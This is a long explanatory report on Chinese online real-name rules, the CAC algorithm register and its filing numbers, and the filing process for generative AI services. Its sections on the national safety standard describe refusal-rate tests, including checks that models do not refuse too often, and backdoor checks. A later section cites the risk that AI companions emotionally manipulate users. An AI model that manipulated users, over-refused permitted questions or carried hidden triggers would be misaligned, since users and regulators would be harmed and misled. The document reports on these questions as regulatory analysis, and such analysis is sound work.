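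The service gives users real protection from companies and thieves. It offers little protection from the state, since officials could already trace a verified account through the platform and the phone operator, and a central record could make this faster. The objection will be much stronger if the certificate becomes difficult to refuse, and two draft laws from 2026 would make refusing it harder.

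### New duties in the draft laws

The Ministry of Public Security published its draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law on 31 January 2026. In mid-February, NPC Observer's tracking page for the bill, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, listed it as not yet enacted. Most of the present rule applies to companies. The draft would add detailed prohibitions for users and require companies to check people again after registration.

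Article 12 would prohibit registering with a false identity or a SIM card made for machines, buying, selling or renting accounts in breach of the rules, and holding large numbers of other people's accounts without a good reason. Lending an account would be an offence if the lender knew that someone was using it for crime. The police could confiscate the proceeds and fine an offender up to ten times their value, or up to 200,000 yuan if there were little or no proceeds. In serious cases they could also detain the offender for up to 15 days. Regulators could put offenders on a blacklist and order companies to restrict their cards and accounts.

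Article 16 would require telecoms companies, banks and internet platforms to perform "dynamic" identity checks. They would check users again when an account behaved abnormally, and more often in places or periods with high levels of online crime. A company would have to restrict, suspend or end service for anyone who failed. If the user objected, the company would have to investigate promptly and restore service if the user then passed.

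Article 17 would let companies use the state identity service for ordinary registration, as they can now. For accounts at risk of being used for crime, regulators could order companies to verify the user again through the state service or a similar method. Because a similar method would be allowed, the state certificate would not be strictly compulsory, but a company under such an order would have an obvious reason to choose the method the regulator had named.

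The draft would also limit how many accounts one person may open. People who make or sell tools that fake a device's location would have to file with the authorities and record the identities of their buyers and users, making the location tag harder to evade. The maximum fine for a company that neglects identity checks would rise from 500,000 to 5 million yuan.

The CAC's draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law, open for comment until 28 August 2026, repeats the real-name rule. It would also require platforms that detect a risk of collective online abuse to verify suspicious accounts again, through the state service or by other means.

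In *China* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that the draft cybercrime law addresses real crimes, including fraud and child abuse material, but objects that its offences, such as disrupting real-name management, are worded so broadly that the government could use them to punish legitimate speech. It also notes that the draft gives no clear way off the blacklist. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, goes further and argues that the bill would effectively end technical anonymity because it restricts privacy tools based on what they can do, regardless of the user's intent.

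Nie's conclusion is a little strong, since borrowed accounts and foreign services would still exist. But the draft treats many ways of avoiding identification as violations in themselves, so a user could break the law by evading an identity check even if they posted nothing illegal.

### Identity rules in other countries

South Korea is the closest comparison because it adopted a real-name law and then abandoned it. From 2007 large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2009 the government extended the requirement to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still appear under nicknames, as in China. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply.

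South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's real-name law in August 2012, four months before China's legislature adopted its decision requiring real-name registration. The judges found no clear evidence that the law had reduced illegal posts. They also found that it discouraged lawful speech, drove users to foreign sites and put personal data at risk. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of two Korean services.

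Some of these reasons are weaker in China. The state blocks many of the foreign sites users might move to, and the new identity service is meant to reduce the data that companies hold. The concern about lawful speech does apply, but Chinese users have no comparable way to raise it because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional.

In the United States, the constitution protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Courts can still order a platform to reveal a user if someone brings a plausible legal claim, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. But a law requiring every user to register an identity before posting would be hard to defend against a constitutional challenge.

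German law gives providers almost the opposite duty to China's. They must let people use their online services anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is technically possible and reasonable. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to Facebook and held that two long-standing users could appear under pseudonyms, though Facebook could still require their real names at registration.

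That ruling produced an arrangement that looks much like China's, in which the service holds a user's verified name and the public sees a pseudonym. Germany also requires identity checks for prepaid SIM cards, so the police can trace many German accounts through a phone number. The important difference is that German services may choose whether to ask for a real name, whereas a Chinese platform breaks the law if it lets an unverified person post.

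## How an algorithm is filed and numbered

Since March 2022 the CAC has kept a register of algorithms that recommend, rank or generate online content for people in China. A company that uses such an algorithm describes it to the CAC, which publishes a short entry and issues a number beginning 网信算备. In this prefix, 网信 is short for the CAC's Chinese name, 算 means "algorithm" and 备 means "filing".

Two sets of rules create the duty to file an algorithm. The CAC issued the provisions on algorithmic recommendation jointly with MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English text of them. The provisions on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. In April 2026 the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 still listed both as current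 law.

### The five types of algorithm

The 2022 provisions cover more than recommendation. Under Article 2, they apply to five types of algorithm, and to similar technologies, when a service in mainland China uses them to give people information. The CAC's first published list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), includes all five types among its 30 algorithms from 24 companies.

| Type | What it does | Example from the first list | Entries |
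|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis | Creates or alters content | Kuaishou's tool for editing users' photos and videos | 2 |
| Personalised push | Chooses items for one user from that user's data | Taobao's product recommendations | 17 |
| Ranking and selection | Orders items in a chart or chosen list | Weibo's hot search list | 4 |
| Search and filtering | Finds items that match a query, or screens items out | Baidu's search engine | 4 |
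| Dispatch and decision-making | Allocates work or predicts timings | Meituan's matching of orders to delivery riders | 3 |

The rules include the last type largely because of delivery riders. Meituan's algorithm estimates when an order will arrive and picks the rider, so it affects how fast riders have to work. Dangerous working conditions for riders were among the social problems that the rules addressed, according to *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under a separate article, platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest.

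### Which services have to file

The test for who must file is whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The 2022 provisions do not define this phrase. Its definition comes from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments, as *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by 王渝伟 and 杨欣如 of the law firm Guantao, explains.

A service meets the test if it offers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, chat groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreams, information sharing or mini-programs, or includes one of these functions. So does any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to take a particular action. A shopping app could qualify because of its customer forum alone.

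王 and 杨 advise companies to read the test broadly and assume that it may cover any service that supplies information to the public. The first list supports this advice. It includes DingTalk's software for turning voice messages into text and Cainiao's predictions of when parcels will arrive, neither of which has much to do with public opinion. Those companies may, however, have filed out of caution rather than because the CAC insisted.

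### Deep synthesis and its suppliers

Article 23 of the 2023 provisions defines deep synthesis to include chatbots, face swapping, music generation and 3D reconstruction (English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Much of this already fell under the first of the five types. The law firm Zhong Lun explains in its guide for companies, *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023), that the CAC's form treats the two categories as one, so filers don't have to work out which one applies.

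The bigger change was to bring in suppliers. If a firm sold voice-cloning software to a dozen apps, the 2022 provisions required only the apps to file, because they provided the service to users. Article 19 of the 2023 provisions requires "technical supporters", such as this firm, to file as well.

The article is unclear about which suppliers must file. The official Chinese text applies the public opinion test to service providers, then requires technical supporters to file "with reference to" (参照) that rule. Read strictly, this requires every supplier to file, even one whose customers have no public audience. 解, 任 and 周 apply the test to suppliers too, which would exempt such a firm.

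A company that builds a model and also offers it to the public files once in each role, as Baidu did for ERNIE. A company that buys the technology must file as a provider even if its supplier has already filed. Within a corporate group, the subsidiary that controls the algorithm can file for the others. Zhong Lun warns that if a different subsidiary holds the product's ICP number, the filer may have to explain how the two companies are related. This is one of the few points where the CAC compares a filing with a record held elsewhere.

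### The procedure

The CAC opened an online filing system on the day the 2022 provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Companies used it to submit and track filings, and the public could search the results. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced it with a single system that also takes filings for generative AI and blockchain services, according to the CAC's notice.

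A company first submits its own details and a document on how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security. Zhong Lun says this document should describe the department in charge and the company's policies on self-assessment, monitoring, staff violations, emergencies and ethics review. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau also lists a signed letter of commitment. An official has to approve the company before it can submit information about the algorithm.

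The filer next gives the algorithm's name, type, launch date and area of application, then answers more detailed questions. For a generative algorithm, the filer writes an introduction of up to 200 words and lists the types of input and output data. The filer also states whether the input includes biometric or identity information, where the training data came from, and whether those data include personal information or material from abroad. Other questions concern the hardware, the labelling of output and the handling of harmful or false content. Many answers are yes-or-no ticks or menu choices.

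At this stage the filer also uploads a security self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The report covers the algorithm's workflow, data and model, its use in the service, the risks and the measures against them. It must also describe "intervention strategies", the ways the company overrides or adjusts the algorithm's results. Deep synthesis providers add sections on moderation, labelling, rumours and users' rights. The text for publication sets out the algorithm's basic principles, operation, uses and purpose. Zhong Lun advises companies to follow industry practice in this text and to avoid revealing trade secrets.

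Finally, a service provider describes in its filing the products and functions that rely on the algorithm, and a technical supporter describes the support it offers to other companies.

The 2022 provisions set four deadlines, all in working days. A provider must file within 10 days of starting its service. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 days to record a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or to reject an incomplete filing and explain why. The provider has 10 days to report a change in the filed information and 20 days to cancel the filing if it closes the service. It must also show the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.

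Zhong Lun reports from its own cases that a filing may take more than two months rather than the 30 days, because officials send papers back for revision and the company resubmits them. Even so, lawyers ChinaTalk interviewed in 2024 considered the algorithm filing largely a formality compared with the one for generative AI, in which officials test the product.

Article 24 allows developers 10 days after launch to file, but many need a filing number before launch because they distribute through app stores. Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires those stores to check filings and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. In August 2023, 解石坡 and 赵攀 of Han Kun described how a leading app store had removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July and referred their developers to the deep synthesis rules.

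### What the CAC sees and what the public sees

The published entry contains only part of what a company submits. Sheehan and Du worked this out in 2022 from the filing system's user manual, which anyone could download. The manual included screenshots of pages that the public register leaves out.

| Information | CAC | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Company, algorithm name and type, product | Yes | Yes |
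| Purpose and general operation | Yes | Yes, in the company's own words |
| Names and sources of training datasets | Yes | No |
| Use of biometric or personal information | Yes | No |
| Security self-assessment report | Yes | No |
| Source code | Not as part of the filing | No |

Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that officials would get direct access to algorithms or their source code, and further reporting supported their conclusion. Some observers had taken the 2022 provisions to mean that officials would get this access. Officials can ask for more later, since Article 28 lets them carry out inspections and requires companies to supply technical and data support. Article 29 requires officials to keep business secrets confidential.

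### The published lists

The entries in the first batch usually ran to a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du thought them almost empty of useful detail, and gave Weibo's hot search list as an example. According to its entry, Weibo scores a topic roughly like this:

(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

They pointed out that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could have guessed this. The entry does not explain how or over what period Weibo measures each kind of popularity, or how it sets the multiplier.

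The formula also does not reflect Article 11, which obliges providers to set up manual intervention and to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, including hot search lists. A score based only on popularity therefore cannot fully explain which topics reach the list. Tencent discloses a little more in its entry for the main headlines in its news app. It mentions that it orders stories through "intervention strategies", but not who intervenes or by what criteria.

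The register grew quickly. By July 2023 the CAC had published four lists under the 2022 provisions and a first list for deep synthesis. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) reports 487 new algorithms in the batch of 5 August 2024, 16 times as many as in the first list. The spread of generative AI and the new duty on suppliers probably both contributed.

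That figure covers one batch. Adding up the batches would give the number of algorithms ever filed, which is higher than the number in use because some companies later cancel their filings. The CAC lists generative AI services separately and publishes a running total for them. By 31 October 2026, it had reached 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

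### Decoding Alibaba's number

One of Alibaba's numbers is 网信算备330110507206401230035号. The 2022 provisions require the CAC to issue a number but do not explain how to read it. The meanings in the table are inferred from the 30 numbers on the August 2022 list, which all have 21 digits, like Alibaba's.

| Digits | Probable meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 330110 | The company's district, Yuhang in Hangzhou | Matches the official code for that district |
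| 50720640 | The company | Stays the same across one company's filings and differs between companies |
| 1 | Generation and synthesis | The digits 1 to 5 follow the order of the types in Article 2, in all 30 cases |
| 23 | The year, 2023 | All 30 numbers from 2022 have 22 here |
| 003 | Third filing of this type by this company | Baidu's two search and filtering algorithms have 001 and 002 |
| 5 | Unknown | The last digit is odd in all 30 cases |

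The government publishes the district codes, so anyone can look up 330110. We can safely infer that the CAC borrowed these codes for its numbers. Of the five Hangzhou companies on the list, Tmall, Taobao, DingTalk and Cainiao have 330110, while a parenting app's developer has 330106, the code for a different district of the city.

Kimi's number provides a further check because it was not on the August 2022 list. It divides into 110108, 89678610, 1, 24, 002 and 3. Read in the same way, this is a company in Beijing's Haidian district making its second filing for a generative algorithm, in 2024. The year and algorithm type match Moonshot's filing of June 2024 under the deep synthesis rules.

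Other parts are less certain. The counter appears to restart for each type, since Baidu's ranking algorithm also has 001, but the list covers only one year, so it is unclear whether the counter also restarts every January. The parenting app has 002 although the list has no 001 for its developer, so a gap in the sequence need not mean that a published filing is missing. The eight digits for the company end in 0 in every case, so the company's code may be only seven digits long, with the 0 serving some other function.

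The final digit looks like a check digit, which lets a computer catch typing errors, but whatever the CAC uses it for, it probably follows a different rule. An ordinary check digit would be even about half the time, so the chance of getting an odd digit 30 times in a row would be about one in a billion.

### What the number identifies

The number refers to an algorithm that a particular company uses in the products it has listed. The eight digits in Alibaba's number don't match any of the four companies in its group that share the district code on the first list, so the filer is probably a fifth company. Someone who wants its name has to look up the number. In the new system people can search by company, filing name or number, according to the technology news site IT之家.

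One number can cover several products, and one product can have several numbers. ByteDance filed a single recommendation algorithm for Douyin, the news app Toutiao and the video app Xigua. Baidu had three numbers on the same list, two of which covered its main app, one for search results and one for its chart of trending topics. A user who sees an odd result in that app needs to know which algorithm produced it to find the right number.

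The number does not identify a particular version of an algorithm. The form, as Zhong Lun reproduces it, has a field for the launch date but none for a version number or a hash (a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does). Companies retrain and adjust recommendation algorithms all the time. They must report changes to the information they filed, but a description as general as Weibo's would remain accurate through almost any adjustment.

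If a company runs the same algorithm on a thousand servers, or tests two variants of it on different users, all of them share one filing number. An investigator who wants to know why a user saw a certain video last March can use the number to find the company, but the explanation has to come from the company's own records. Article 28 requires providers to keep network logs, so some of those records should exist.

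### Whether the register makes algorithms transparent

Zhong Lun describes the filing as a tool for enforcing the legal requirements of algorithmic transparency, but the public gains little from it. An outsider can learn that an algorithm exists, which company is responsible for it, what kind it is and roughly which data it uses. This is useful to a journalist mapping the industry or a delivery rider who wants to confirm that software assigns the orders, but it does not help anyone discover whether the algorithm treats people unfairly.

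Sheehan and Du compare the register with model cards, short documents in which AI developers describe a model's uses, performance and limits. Many model cards report how well a model works for different demographic groups, and developers write them for both experts and ordinary readers. In the Chinese system, the detailed material goes to the government, which decides what counts as a risk, and the public receives a summary with little to evaluate.

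Other parts of the 2022 provisions do more for users than the register does, and they apply whether or not an algorithm has a filing number. Services must let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the service has attached to them. They must also explain an algorithm's decision if it has a major effect on a user's rights or interests.

刘田龙 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that the rules do not make clear what a filing must contain and lack a proper mechanism for disclosing it. Liu also finds that lawyers disagree about the legal nature of a filing, and proposes treating it as an act that records facts without deciding the company's rights. This would fit Article 25, which requires officials to accept any filing whose papers are complete.

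The CAC sees far more than the public does, but most of what it sees is the company's own account. Some parts of that account are easier to check than others. An official can check whether a service labels its images by generating one and inspecting the file. It is much harder to tell from a list of dataset names whether the training data contain personal information. If a company leaves an awkward intervention strategy out of its self-assessment, an official may have no reason to suspect that it exists. The CAC can cancel a filing if it discovers that the company obtained it with false information.

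Regulators' expertise is another limit. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The CAC has handled many more filings since then, so its staff have presumably learned a good deal. But any regulator would still face part of this difficulty, because even the developers of a deep learning system often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

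### What the register gives regulators

The best argument for the register is that it helps officials learn what to ask, even without transparency in this sense. Before 2022, as Sheehan and Du put it, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". From even a thin description, the CAC learns which algorithms matter and where its knowledge has gaps, and it can use this to ask more questions. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early efforts to control the internet and social media, which many observers thought clumsy and futile. The government learned how the industry worked and tightened its rules step by step until they served its purposes.

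If a feature causes a scandal, officials can also use the filing to find the legal entity behind it and the department that the company made responsible for algorithm security. The CAC could easily find Tencent or Baidu without a register, so this is more useful for the hundreds of algorithms in the later deep synthesis batches, particularly where the filer is a supplier whose name users never see.

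A third benefit is that companies must create a security department, write policies and assess their own risks before they can file. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, lists this and the collection of information among the system's main achievements. It also finds that authorities do not fully carry out their filing duties and that the review rules need work. It proposes stricter review for some classes of algorithm, sharing of filing information between departments, and random inspections, without which a company could write the required policies and then ignore them.

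Events since 2022 partly support Sheehan and Du's prediction. The CAC built on the first register by adding suppliers in 2023 and then a separate procedure for generative AI. But it also began requiring test accounts for generative AI, which suggests that officials did not think a company's written description was enough to judge a chatbot.

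## Filing and registering generative AI services

A company that offers a chatbot, image generator or similar service to the public in China usually has to complete a second filing, in which officials test the product itself. This filing arose from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI.

### How one article led to two filings

Under the interim measures, a provider is responsible for the content its service generates. It must keep that content in line with "core socialist values", train its model on lawfully obtained data, and correct the model if it produces illegal content. Officials inspecting a service can ask where its training data came from, how much there is and how the company labelled it.

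Article 17 requires a provider whose service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. It does not mention a separate filing for models. It also sets no deadline of its own, but the 2022 provisions allow ten working days after launch. The CAC's April 2023 draft required both the assessment and the filing before launch, but the final text dropped the word "before".

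The CAC restored the earlier timing in practice. Lawyers who spoke to ChinaTalk between April and June 2024 described a "dual registration system", in which the CAC had kept the algorithm filing and added a new one for large models. One said that practice had started first and that formal law might follow. The CAC barely announced the change, and the main public sign of it was a list of filed models separate from the algorithm register.

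A public chatbot may need both filings because the algorithm filing contains the company's description of how its system generates content, while the model filing involves officials examining what the system produces. The lawyers said that a company usually files its algorithm first, then its model if the product is open to the public. But the algorithm filing that Kimi displays came seven months after its model filing.

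It is less clear which products count as facing the public. Some people in the industry told ChinaTalk that officials read the term broadly and applied it to certain products sold only to other businesses.

### The 31 risks

Before applying, a provider assesses its own service. Since 1 November 2025 the benchmark has been the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which replaced the February 2024 technical document TC260-003. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But the standard's introduction links it to filing and registration work, and a company that ignored it would have to convince officials in some other way.

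The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
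| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive uses | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the rest. It must update the bank monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly.

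### Sample sizes and pass rates

The company draws random samples from its question banks and training data, and checks them by hand, with software or both.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each |
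| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% mark appears in the main text of the standard. The other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods, which gives assessors a way to check compliance but is less binding.

With a 90% pass mark, a model could pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers contained one of the 31 risks. The mark is stricter than it sounds because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. Officials ask for a test account with the filters off so that they can see the raw output. The sample size also limits the role of luck, since a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would pass only about one test in forty.

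The refusal tests include questions a model should answer, which must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. A model that declined every political question would fail this set, though it would do well on the questions it should refuse. The company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

A bigger weakness is that companies write their own test questions and could make them easy, though they appear to use far more questions than the standard requires. A later ChinaTalk article, *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they use 20,000 to 70,000.

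The company must also not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and keep the computers that train it separate from those that serve users. If the company trains on what users type, it must let them turn this off easily, for example within four clicks.

Some of the companies tested under the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A police ministry research institute and several universities also took part. In its introduction, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter rules on training data when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

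### Review by the province and the CAC

The company attaches its self-assessment report to the application, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. The report can exceed 100 pages. The provincial CAC office and then the national CAC review the documents and test the service.

In 2024 the procedure was less settled. Some of ChinaTalk's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some lawyers said that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but the lawyers could not name the agencies. Nobody outside the process knew exactly what the testers asked, though everyone ChinaTalk interviewed expected political and other content to come first.

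One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. But a company could keep trying for a long time without outsiders knowing, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. Provincial offices announce these as they happen, and the CAC combines them into a national notice, now about every two months.

### Filing that works like approval

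Two specialists disagreed about whether registration amounted to licensing at first. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studied the algorithm register for Carnegie, wrote that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

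ChinaTalk's interviews supported Sheehan's main point because officials could test a product before release and keep it offline. Later accounts also support it. Companies that sell help with filings tell customers to wait for the result before launching, and one of them, BotSmart, advertises the rule as mandatory review before launch. When Apple's AI features completed their filing in July 2026, the technology site Engadget ran the headline *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026).

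The legal difference still matters to companies waiting for a decision. Reviews of generative AI typically take two to five months, compared with the 30 working days in the algorithm provisions, and a company that hears nothing has no formal refusal to challenge.

### Registration for applications that call a filed model

Many companies don't train their own models. A travel firm that sends its customers' questions to Qwen and shows them the answers only needs to register the application locally, because Alibaba has already filed the model.

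Registration avoids repeating the model tests for every application, but the CAC reserves it for services that directly call a filed model's capabilities. A company that downloads an open model and trains it further is running a changed model, so the earlier tests may no longer reflect how it behaves. When a ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had done this with Qwen, the vendors quoted prices for a full filing.

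### Reading and displaying the number

Filing numbers for generative AI are easier to read than those for algorithms because they write out the place and the product in Latin letters.

| Number | Service | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 | Alibaba's Qwen language model | Filing |
| Beijing-MoonShot-20231016 | Kimi | Filing |
| Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 | Alibaba's image model | Filing |
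| Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features | Filing |
| Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081 | Alibaba's Qwen app | Registration |

The first eight digits of the number are a date, possibly the day the provincial office accepted the application. It cannot be the date of completion, because Moonshot finished its filing in November 2023 and the CAC announced Apple's in July 2026, 13 months after the date in Apple's number.

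The last four digits, which the 2023 numbers lack, look like a running count for each place. Shanghai's filing numbers went from 0024 in October 2024 to 0057 in June 2025. The S in the Qwen app's number probably marks a registration. Registrations seem to have their own count, since S0081 is higher than 0057 but has an earlier date.

The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 requires applications already on the market to disclose which filed or registered service they use, by showing the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This goes further than the national standard, which treats disclosure of the underlying model as optional. For users of small apps, this disclosure may be the only way to learn which company's model they are using.

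Like an algorithm filing number, this number does not show which version is running. After an important update, the standard requires the company to repeat the safety assessment in-house and keep the records, but not to file again. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions only one service whose filed information had changed. Chinese companies release new versions far more often than that, so most updates probably never lead to a change in the filing.

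### How many services have filed

By the end of 2024 the CAC had recorded 302 filings, 238 of them from that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex, a regulatory news service, summarizes the 2025 figures in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from CAC notices, partly through Digital Policy Alert, the business newspaper Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and later reports.

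| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 | Digital Policy Alert; totals calculated |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
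| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster and overtook new filings in the summer, as one would expect with more companies building on existing models. The totals equal the sum of the additions, so they still include services that have closed.

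ChinaTalk reports over 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba. That count must include algorithm filings, since the generative AI total was still below 1,300 in late 2026.

Filings are concentrated in a few cities. Beijing had about 30% of all filed models at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

### AI that runs on phones

On 15 July 2026 the CAC published filings for seven services that run generative AI on the phone itself. According to Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026), they belong to Apple, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and ZTE. The CAC added three more in September and October.

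Generative AI services that run on the phone are harder to supervise because the provider cannot filter an answer on its servers if the phone never contacts them. The national standard moves part of the filtering onto the device. Users must activate the service through an official channel, and a security module on the phone checks the output against a keyword list. When the phone is online, the provider sends it new keywords and security patches.

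The module must also keep safety logs that the phone can upload when it connects or that someone can export. People may choose on-device AI because their requests stay on the phone, and a log that can leave the phone weakens that advantage. The standard does not list the contents of a log, so the loss of privacy depends on what each company records.

Apple made its filing through a subsidiary in Shanghai. Apple had announced the Apple Intelligence features in 2024, and Sina reports that some phones sold in China briefly received them on 31 March 2026 before Apple withdrew them. After the filing, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai on 15 October that a test version would arrive later that month with translation, writing tools and image editing, but without the new version of the Siri assistant (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*,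 2026).

According to the same article, filing numbers now appear in phone licensing records. Phones need a network access licence from MIIT, and the ministry's updated record for Apple's first foldable phone includes the filing numbers of three AI models, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. The article does not establish that MIIT would refuse a licence to a phone whose model had no number, but an official renewing the licence can now see whether the phone's AI has been filed with the CAC.

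Each filing also seems to cover particular kinds of device. In November, Yicai reported that Apple had completed a further filing step for tablets and laptops.

### Services that imitate people

China added rules for AI companions in 2026. Five agencies, including the CAC and the police ministry, issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research tools are not covered unless they also involve continuing emotional interaction.

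The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes emotional inducement as the main risk that the measures address. An AI that responds to someone's emotional needs for months can begin to influence or even manipulate them. Testing single answers would not reveal this.

The draft measures would also have required a provider to carry out a security assessment and report to the CAC when it launched or substantially changed a human-like function, when the service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when serious risks appeared, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Because these thresholds come from the draft, a company should check the April text for its current duties.

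In practice, the CAC handles human-like services through the existing generative AI filing process. Its notice for September and October includes one such service among 133 new filings. Some providers may also need an ethics review. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, rules from spring 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

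Two of China's most popular chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew features just as the new measures took effect. Both had let users create "agents", here meaning chatbots with a chosen name, personality and way of speaking, such as a tutor, a fictional character or a companion. At the start of July, Doubao told users that it would close this feature on 15 July. Qwen announced that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, a South China Morning Post report, adds that Qwen users would lose access to their earlier conversations.

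Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as the reason, so timing is the main evidence linking the closure to the measures. The link is plausible because neither company could easily tell which agents the measures covered. A user might set up a language tutor and come to treat it as a friend. Closing the feature was simpler for Alibaba and ByteDance than monitoring a huge number of private conversations for signs of attachment.

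Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticised the proposed rules before the final text appeared. They wanted a clearer definition of the services covered, different duties for direct and indirect providers, and attention to users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection. The distinction between providers matters for user-made agents because the platform supplies the model but the user writes the agent's personality.

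### Cost, delay and filing agents

The filing requirement has created a market for help with the paperwork. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao quoted a ChinaTalk writer 15,000 to 80,000 yuan, about $2,000 to $11,000, for a generative AI filing. One seller offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the customer improved the model, predicted a review of about four months, and promised a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. Others offered to revise the documents until they passed.

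The fee hardly matters to a large company, but the delay may hurt a small one more than the fee does. If its application fails and it starts again, it could be a year from launch, and by then competitors may have better models. A five-person start-up also faces the same requirements as Alibaba.

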